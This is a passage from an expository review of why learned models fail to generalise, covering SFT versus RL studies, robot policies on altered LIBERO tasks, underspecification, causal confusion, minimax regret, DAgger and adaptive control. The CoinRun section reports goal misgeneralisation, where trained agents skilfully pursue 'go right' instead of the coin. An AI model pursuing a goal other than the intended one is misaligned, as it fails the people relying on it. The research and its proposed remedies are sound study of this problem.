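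In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated what the SFT models had learned. They used the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and renamed Sokoban's movement commands for the test. They also ran a fake test in which the instructions gave the new commands but the scoring still used the old ones. A Qwen model trained on bare answers solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, none with renamed commands, and 93% in the fake test. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the instruction listing the commands, which never varied in training.

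Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions during training, which raised success with renamed commands to between 84% and 92%. The table shows the percentage of card game problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved in their experiments.

| Training | Face cards count 10 | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 |
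| SFT on worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 |

Varying the rules was therefore not enough on the test that Chu and colleagues used (last column). It taught the model to read the rule, but the training problems contained no card worth more than 10. Worked reasoning produced the improvement, and Lin and colleagues got that reasoning from a model they had first trained with RL on the same game. Their result shows that imitation can pass on a rule that generalises, but not that SFT could have found the rule without RL. They also picked the saved versions that did best on average across these tests, which inflates the scores in every row.

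In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) objected to the comparison itself. They tested the models throughout training and found that success under the new rule peaks early in SFT, then falls while success under the old rule used in training keeps rising. One Qwen model fell from 19.7% to 12.8% under the new rule while rising from 20.1% to 67.5% under the old one. RL applied partway through, when the new-rule score was 14.1%, returned it to the early peak of 19.7%, but no higher. RL applied at the end lowered the score to 9.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores what SFT has destroyed. The test had 234 problems, so the recovery amounts to 13 of them, and some of the smaller changes are probably noise. A designer could not stop at the peak without cases from the new source, because scores under the old rule don't show when it occurs.

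The model was specialising in a rule that would soon change. Jin and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting because the model was still improving on held-out problems from the old source.

Two later papers studied a milder shift, from mathematics to other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the models showed the familiar weak transfer. After eight passes, Qwen3-14B-Base's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Scores on several tests dipped before they recovered, so a short run would have understated the transfer. Weaker models gained little, and the training made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

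Longer SFT helped here but lowered success under the new rule in the card game. The two shifts differ because checking one's work is as useful in science as in mathematics, but counting a king as 10 is wrong once the rule changes its value to 13.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that RL usually gets more data. It learns from eight attempts at each problem, while SFT typically sees one correct solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL (about 138,000, including wrong ones), it did about as well on general reasoning. It did better than RL when a tenth of the attempts came from a stronger model. The rest came from the RL-trained model, so here too SFT was copying what RL had found.

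The slogan is therefore too broad. SFT on short answers to one fixed set of instructions does generalise badly when the instructions change, and nobody has overturned that result. The later experiments suggest that much of this failure came from the training data and from when training stopped. It is less clear whether SFT can match RL without drawing on an RL-trained model.

### Robot policies on altered tasks

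LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores mean little because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. They moved the objects further, reworded the instructions, and changed the goals and the surroundings. Success fell to near zero in most tests with moved objects or changed goals. Of the three models tested, OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and pi0.5 did so beyond about 0.4.

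Zhou and colleagues also tested what the models were relying on. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air where it used to be. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the arm's movements. Like the Sokoban models, the policies had ignored information they did not need in training.

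Zhou and colleagues call this overfitting and memorisation. *Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy* (Horprasert, Apriaskar and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a simulated walker's failure under changed dynamics as overfitting caused by distribution shift. But if overfitting means extra error on new cases from the same source, it does not explain the fall from 90% to zero, which happens when the source changes. A policy that succeeds on 90% of the standard test can have a generalisation gap of at most 10 points, because it cannot exceed 100% on its training cases.

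Whether the collapse counts as overfitting depends on how one defines the source of the cases. If the source is "this task, with the objects anywhere on the table", then hundreds of demonstrations with the bottle in one place cover only one layout, just as millions of steps in Procgen covered perhaps twenty levels. The standard test then isn't properly held out, and one would expect a learner that has seen only one case to collapse.

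Later results show that policies handle some changes much better than others. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applies seven kinds of change, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 69.6% of the time overall. It reached 93.3% with new backgrounds but 31.9% when the robot started in a different position. *RoboSeed* (October 2026) reported 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered tasks without further training, with 94.92% under new lighting and 65.67% with a moved camera. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't establish causes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% overall and 96.2% with a changed starting position, but only 58.4% when the objects were rearranged. The best policies no longer show the near-total collapse seen in 2025, though changes to camera position and object layout remain hard.

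Scores on altered scenes depend on the training data as well as the test. *StarVLA-α* (2026) distinguishes a policy trained only on standard LIBERO, which has to transfer to the altered scenes, from one trained on a dataset designed for robustness, which may simply have fitted those scenes.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a policy with separate parts for finding the object and for moving the arm. The policy's success still dropped on rearranged scenes when the researchers gave it the object's true location, so the part that moves the arm was at fault. The researchers attribute this to placements outside the training distribution, but a policy that had overfitted to a few layouts would fail in the same way.

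Researchers would have to control how they sample layouts to separate overfitting from shift. They could train policies on different numbers of layouts drawn at random from one region of the table, keeping the total number of demonstrations constant. They would then test each policy on fresh attempts at its training layouts, new layouts from the same region, and layouts outside it. Any drop in performance between the training layouts and new ones from the same region is overfitting, and it should shrink as the number of training layouts grows. Any further drop outside the region is due to shift, and training on more layouts from inside the region may not reduce it at all.

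## When several rules fit the past cases equally well

The refund agent's wide rule, "if the parcel is late, refund", agrees on all 200 past cases with the narrower rule that covers only parcels the shop shipped. Learning from these cases is underspecified, meaning that they don't determine which rule the agent should have. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a held-out test drawn from them, because the two rules would agree on those too.

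Both refund rules have a true error of zero on the shop's own parcels, so their generalisation gap is also zero, and more of the same cases would not help the agent choose between them. This differs from overfitting, where a rule does worse on held-out cases from the same source and more cases from that source usually help. The harm appears only when the cases shift, but the agent settled on one of the rules long before, through its inductive bias and chance details of its training.

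### Models that differ only in their random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out cases.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5). The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and about 4.5% in the second. The starting values given to a fitting program determine which version it returns.

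D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the test images (standard deviation 2.4 points). A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

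Most of the damage, however, was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, while the copies typically differed from that average by two or three points. D'Amour and colleagues attribute shared failures to a different problem, in which the wrong rule scores best on the available cases. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its score, because the ink reflected a doctor's judgement. In an underspecified problem, a good rule is among the best-scoring ones, but training may miss it.

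A failure shared by every copy of a network can still come from underspecification. The copies have the same inductive bias, so they may all learn the same wrong rule. Agreement between training runs is therefore poor evidence against underspecification, although disagreement is good evidence of it.

### An effect taken for a cause

In imitation learning, the record often contains something that is correlated with the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. "Brake when the light is on" therefore fits the record nearly as well as "brake when someone is in the road". When the policy is driving, though, the light comes on only after it has braked, so a policy that relies on the light fails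 to brake for a pedestrian. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. A policy trained with the dashboard masked drives better, even though it has less information.

To produce this failure on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs in five simple control tasks and video games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. With this extra information, policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. Yet all of them had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in the game Pong, policies trained with the number on screen had a lower validation loss than those trained without it.

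The same thing had happened in a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in a realistic video game. The policy given the car's past positions did better on held-out demonstrations than the policy without them, but it covered only 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, although these counts varied widely.

The rule that drove worse did better on the held-out cases, so the two rules were not simply tied. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, which suggests a likely reason. If the camera shows the hazard poorly, the light carries real information about what the driver saw, so a rule that uses it predicts the driver's braking better. That rule stops working once no driver is there to turn the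 light on. This case is closer to the ink marks than to the two refund rules.

de Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They treat each part of the situation as something that either does or does not cause the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes for n parts. They train a single network on random subsets of the parts, so that it holds a policy for every subset, then run some of these policies and record the total reward of each. With 30 parts, as in their version of Pong, there are over a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each part adds to the reward instead of trying them all. On the two simplest tasks it found the true causes within tens of episodes.

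In another version, the expert said what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most. This helped on the simple tasks but not in the video games. Both versions need a description of the situation that keeps causes and accidents in separate parts. De Haan and colleagues also tested them only where they had added the misleading information themselves.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, also describes this kind of confusion outside imitation, in reward functions that robots learned from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours, even when there were a great many comparisons.

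### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

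Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for a policy that keeps its skills in new situations but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how probable the policy's path would be under a policy that pursues some goal and under an arbitrary policy with no goal. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that reliably went to the wrong square, and 7% to one that got stuck. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

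Overfitting is a poor explanation here. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the generalisation gap in Procgen. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. An agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident, so a rate above half is not evidence that it was seeking the coin.

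Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with every random seed they tried, so comparing runs would not have revealed the problem. But different parts of a single agent had learned different rules. The training algorithm, PPO, trains a second network alongside the policy, called the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall while the policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned about the coin.

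Another experiment shows the role of inductive bias more directly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Following colour or shape would have worked equally well in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

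### Why the best policy hedges

If past cases leave several possibilities open, an agent may do better by allowing for all of them than by committing to one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this holds even when new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in each zoo it visits. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the map. But if it can read only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in new zoos, even though that was the second-best strategy in every zoo it trained in.

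A task is fully observed when the current situation contains everything needed to choose the best action, and partly observed when something relevant is hidden. The zoo is fully observed, since the map gives the answer. For a robot that has seen only a few maps, though, the correct way to read the next one is effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal problem in which each episode has three steps:

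1. Draw one environment at random from those consistent with the training cases, in proportion to how probable each is.
2. Let the agent act in that environment without telling it which one it is.
3. Score the agent by its total reward.

They prove that a policy's expected score in this partly observed problem equals its expected reward on new cases, provided that the assumed probabilities are right. The best policy for the problem is therefore also the best policy for new cases. Such a policy usually needs a memory, because the results of earlier actions give evidence about which environment it is in. Without a memory, it may need to choose actions at random.

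Suppose an agent has to send a complaint to one of two departments, and a department that gets the wrong complaint sends it back. From its past cases, the agent can conclude only that department A is right with probability 80% and B with 20%. If the choice depends on the message alone, the agent will send the same complaint to A every time, and when B is right it will never succeed. An agent that remembers the first attempt tries A and then B, making 0.2 mistakes on average. For an agent without memory, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which are in the ratio 2 to 1. It should choose A two-thirds of the time, and it will make

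0.8 × (3/2 − 1) + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 mistakes on average.

The refund agent could hedge by looking up who shipped the parcel before paying. In all 200 past cases the lookup would have wasted time, so training only for the best score on those cases would discourage it.

The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about the case in front of it, so adding the same amount everywhere is no substitute. Ghosh and colleagues designed a method to reflect this uncertainty. They draw four overlapping samples from the 200 Procgen training levels, train a policy on each, and penalise each policy for departing from a combination of all four. The combination keeps any action that is likely under at least one policy. The method did clearly better than PPO on new levels in three of four games and about as well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO ended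 up worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, and the new method did not. However, the researchers chose the four games for their large generalisation gaps, and four policies can represent only a small part of the agent's uncertainty.

### Varying the training cases

A designer who can produce new training cases can try to settle which rule is right instead of hedging. The usual method is domain randomisation, in which a simulator randomly changes features such as friction, textures or layout before each episode and the agent learns to maximise its average reward over all the variations. Image augmentation, by contrast, alters only the pictures the agent sees. Domain randomisation requires a simulator that can vary the right features. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out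 that a developer may receive only a final score from some environments, for example because a client's network logs are private. They use those scores to adjust the reward in the few environments the developer can observe in full, and they report results comparable to domain randomisation on simulated control tasks.

An average can hide a rare failure. If 1% of the refund agent's training cases came from outside sellers, the wide rule would still be right 99% of the time, and training might well stop there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this observation into a theorem. Rewards in their setting run from 0 to 1. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal, such as "go right", can earn over C less than the best possible reward there, where C is a fixed amount. The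 share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in use.

A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, and α ≤ ε, it may accept this one. In use, the same policy can lose more than βC on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does also depends on the learner's inductive bias.

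Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the average with the worst regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best reward anyone could get there minus the reward the policy gets. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The proof that this works is short:

- A policy that sees everything relevant about a level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero.
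- A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
- Its average regret is then at most ε for any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use.

For the refund agent, the wide rule has a regret of 1 on any order from an outside seller, however rare those orders are, so minimax-regret training would reject it. This works only if the agent can see who shipped the parcel. If it reads only the message, no policy can be right about both kinds of order, and the guarantee is weaker. Someone must also supply the correct reward for the rare cases, and the training process must be able to find or create them.

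In practice, these methods only approximate the minimum. One stores training levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them again. Another also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with domain randomisation in three simple maze games. In one game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. Domain randomisation needed about 10% of the training levels to have the cheese elsewhere before the agent learned to look for it. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. In a second game, domain randomisation also succeeded with 1%, so the percentage needed depends on the game.

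In the third game, the agent had to collect keys and open chests, and most of the training levels had few keys and many chests. To estimate regret without knowing the best possible reward, the training program used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on that level. In the rare levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well even by chance, so the program underestimated regret there and did not treat these levels as important. The more advanced method then did worse than domain randomisation. When the researchers supplied the true best reward, the method generalised well in all three games, even with distinguishing levels as rare as 1 in 100,000. If the training levels included none, the method could succeed only if its edits could create some.

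### More examples instead of more repetition

Variety also helps when the amount of training is fixed. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on records of actions in artificial worlds, planning puzzles and computer programs. They varied the number of distinct examples from 50 to 1,600 but kept the number of training steps the same, so a model with more examples saw each one less often.

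| Task | 50 examples | 1,600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a valid action in an artificial world | 39.0% | 61.8% |
| Predict the next state of an artificial world | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| Predict a program's output | 19.2% | 28.6% |
| Predict a program's output, given the order of its steps | 18.0% | 37.0% |

Accuracy also rose in 12 of 13 planning puzzles. The test cases were new but followed the same rules as the training cases, so the gains may come from less overfitting. They don't show that more examples would help a model choose between rules that differ only after a shift.

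A second experiment bears more directly on that choice. Long and colleagues trained one model only on sequences of 16 actions and another on a mixture of sequences of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions, with the same number of training examples. The rules of the world were the same at every length. A test using only sequences of 16 actions would have shown almost no difference between the models, which scored within 0.3 points of each other. On single actions, the model trained on the mixture scored 59.4 points higher.

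Showing the same rule at work in more situations helped, but adding more rules made learning harder. When Long and colleagues raised the number of action types from 5 to 20 without adding training, accuracy on the same questions about five of those types fell from 98.7% to 47.7%. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore vary the features that might be accidental. For the refund agent, 20 complaints about orders from outside sellers would be more useful than 2,000 about the shop's own orders.

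### Relations that hold in every source

Designers often cannot create new cases but do have records from several sources, such as different hospitals or couriers. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using the differences between sources to decide which features to trust. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the situation from which one and the same final rule is the best possible in every source. In the practical version, the learner minimises

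sum over sources e of [Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ)²]

where Rₑ is the error in source e, and the slope measures how fast that error would change if one rescaled the rule's output. If the slope is zero everywhere, no source would benefit from a different scaling. The number λ determines how much this matters compared with the error itself.

A frozen tracking page meant very different chances of a lost parcel with the shop's old and new couriers, so the best response to it differed between them. If a warehouse's loss report means a 95% chance of a lost parcel with either courier, the method would favour the report over the frozen page. But it would not help with outside sellers' parcels, because the shop had shipped every parcel itself with both couriers, and "late, so refund" was equally right for both. Variation between sources helps only if it includes the feature that will later matter, which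 here is who ships the parcel.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski criticised the method more generally in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They proved that even in a simple linear setting it can fail unless there are more training sources than misleading features. In a non-linear setting, it can return a rule that nearly satisfies the invariance condition on the training sources but, on sufficiently different sources, does no better than a rule learned by ordinary training.

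Experiments were also discouraging. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who had proposed the method, built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing whether models generalise to new sources. They compared nine algorithms and found that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on past cases, matched the best of them when carefully implemented. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. Choosing settings is very hard when the problem is underspecified, because held-out cases from the old sources may favour the wrong rule and the designer is not supposed to have any cases from the new one.

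One of these tests uses coloured digits. Colour helps predict the label in most of the data, but the relation is reversed in one test set. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training scored 21.1% on the reversed set and invariant risk minimisation 21.5%, both far worse than guessing between the two labels. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so ordinary training can be beaten. But this is one artificial dataset, and the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the winning method.

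Two papers offer related explanations for why ordinary training does so well. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a penalty for differences between sources can raise the error on the training sources, which then carries over to the new one. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) derive a bound on the error in a new source that depends on the complexity of the set of possible rules. They conjecture that the special methods succeed or fail mainly by trading training error against complexity. If so, a designer can make the same trade with ordinary regularisation, choosing its strength by leaving out each source in turn and testing on it.

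These comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly concern image classifiers trained on data from a few sources. They give little reason to expect a general-purpose penalty to select the right control rule, but it is unclear how well they apply to agents built on the much larger pretrained models of 2026.

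## When the rule's own actions change the cases it meets

A control rule's actions help to produce the situations it meets next, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A driving policy that steers slightly too far left gets its next camera view from further left, perhaps from a position absent from its training record. The policy has then caused its own distribution shift, and testing on held-out cases from the old record does not reveal it.

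### How small errors add up in imitation

In imitation learning, a policy learns from cases in an expert's runs, but the new cases it meets come from its own runs. Suppose that, in situations the expert reached, the policy chooses a different action from the expert in 1% of steps on average. Over a 100-step task, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if errors are independent. After the first error, the policy may be in a situation the expert never reached, where the 1% error rate no longer applies.

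Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of T. The bound takes three steps to derive, for a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1:

- Let eₜ be the policy's error at step t in the expert's situations. These errors average e, so they add up to eT.
- Until the policy departs from the expert's choices, it meets only situations that the expert would have met. The probability that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
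- After that error, assume the worst: every remaining step costs 1. The error then adds at most T to the total.

Adding these up gives

extra cost ≤ e₁T + e₂T + … = eT²

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 wrong steps, which is every step in the run. A policy that errs independently with 1% probability at each step and never recovers gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. If each error affected only its own step, the average would be 1. The policy that never recovers averages about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 2.0 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

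Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do show this quadratic growth. In an example they take from earlier work, a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. With a 1% training error rate, their formula gives up to 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

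### Asking the expert about the policy's own situations

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task while the program records the situations it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take control at random for a share of the steps, because a poor policy would otherwise fill the record with situations that a better one never meets.
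3. The expert gives the right action for each recorded situation.
4. The program adds these cases to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then returns the policy that does best in validation.

With DAgger, the extra cost grows only linearly in T if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare a run in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert the rest with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ only if the policy makes an error at step t, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the probability of that error. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, gives

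extra cost ≤ ueT

Here e is the policy's error in the situations it reaches itself, as measured on DAgger's training cases. If an expert driver needs about three steps to correct a bad turn of the wheel, u is about 3, and the bound for 100 steps at a 1% error rate is also about 3. If a bad turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is then no better than eT².

DAgger also needs a set of policies in which at least one does well on all the collected cases, and its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Someone must let an unfinished policy act, and the expert must keep labelling the new situations that result. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, so no person had to label the new situations.

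### When plain imitation is enough

Later work showed that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic, partly because it relies on the error per step. A policy might disagree with the expert at all 100 steps of one run in every 100 and match the expert in the other 99. Its error per step is 1%, so the bound is again 100. But only 1% of its runs go wrong, and each adds at most 100 to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 1.

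*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses p, the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run. The policy's run and the expert's run are identical until the first disagreement, so p is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the policy's. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the policy loses at most Rp on average compared with the expert.

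A standard training objective, the log loss, keeps p small when the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation. At each step it penalises the policy by log(1/q), where q is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a run is log(1/Q), where Q is the probability of making all the expert's choices in that run, so training fits whole runs. With n demonstrations and a set of H policies, the policy's expected loss compared with the expert is, with probability at least 1 − d, at most

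8R ln(2H/d) / n

T does not appear in the formula, but if each step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T, as it does with DAgger when the expert can recover.

Three conditions limit this result:

- The set of policies must include the expert's own rule.
- The policy must share its weights across steps, as most neural policies do. With a separate rule for each step, ln H grows with T, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can still help.
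- The expert must not choose at random. Otherwise the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² when every step earns a reward.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, and the imitator's loss did not grow with the length of the task. Their text-generation results were similar but less clear. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet in practice, since it fails whenever the expert reacts to information missing from the policy's inputs.

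When actions are continuous, a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so p is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in use can then exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. Their proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each system's expert would destabilise the other system, so a policy that imitates closely enough will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

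The theorem covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same random noise in every situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a policy could avoid the problem by action chunking, committing to several actions at a time without checking the situation in between. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies in response to the theorem. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth. These are worst cases, though, and the simulated walker's errors did not build up even though it also had continuous actions.

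### Controllers that stop producing informative data

An adaptive controller keeps updating its rule while it runs, so its actions also determine what it can learn. When it controls well, it needs to make only small adjustments to the system, which produce little information for improving the rule.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace such controllers to autopilots of the 1950s, which had to cope with a wide range of flying conditions. An early design, the MIT rule, adjusts a parameter in whichever direction reduces the current error. The same kind of update can go wrong in a heating controller. Let x be the heater's power above its usual level, in kilowatts, and let y be the room's temperature above its usual level, in degrees:

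y = ax + d

The true value of a is 1, and d = 0.05 is warmth from the sun. The room needs little correction, so x stays at 0.01 and y is 0.06. The controller's model leaves out the sun and predicts âx, where â is its estimate of a. After each measurement it applies the update

new â = â + g(y − âx)x

where g sets the size of the step. The estimate stops moving only when âx = y, which happens at â = 0.06/0.01 = 6. This is parameter drift: the controller attributes the sun's warmth to the heater. In general the estimate moves towards a + d/x, so with x = 1 the same sunshine would move it only to 1.05.

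The estimate drifts slowly. With g = 1, each update closes 0.01% of the remaining gap, so the estimate needs about 6,900 updates to get halfway from 1 to 6. Over those updates the prediction error shrinks from 0.05 to 0.025, so anyone who checks only that error will conclude that the model is improving. The fault appears when somebody asks for 3 more degrees, because a controller with â = 6 adds only 0.5 kilowatts and the room warms by about half a degree. A cold draught could do more damage. With d = −0.05, the estimate moves towards −4, and a controller with a negative estimate turns the heater down when the room is too cold.

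Estimating d as well as a does not solve the problem while x stays the same. Both a = 1 with d = 0.05 and a = 6 with d = 0 fit every measurement. Because the controller has succeeded in holding x steady, its measurements cannot show which pair is right until x changes.

Persistent excitation is the condition that the data keep varying enough to identify all the unknown parameters. Let φ be the list of quantities that multiply the unknowns, here (x, 1). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length W and a fixed positive number c such that, in every window of W steps and for every direction v of length 1,

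sum over the window of (v·φ)² ≥ c

If x stays at 0.01, the sum is zero in the direction proportional to (1, −0.01), so the condition fails. If x alternates between −1 and 1, the sum over any window of W steps, with W even, is W in every direction, and the controller can identify both a and d. The condition applies to every window, so varying x only at start-up is not enough.

Excitation conflicts with the aim of control, because the heater must push the room away from its target temperature to reveal how the room responds. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum with stating this conflict in 1960. Under his concept of dual control, an action must probe the system but be cautious enough to keep it stable. Reinforcement learning researchers call the same conflict the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

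### The Rohrs counterexamples and the X-15

The MIT rule could itself make a system unstable, and from the mid-1960s engineers developed adaptive rules with proofs of stability. The proofs mostly assumed that the model had the right form and only its parameters were unknown. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens when this assumption fails. In its counterexamples, the real system has fast dynamics that the model leaves out, and disturbances that the controller cannot measure affect the output.

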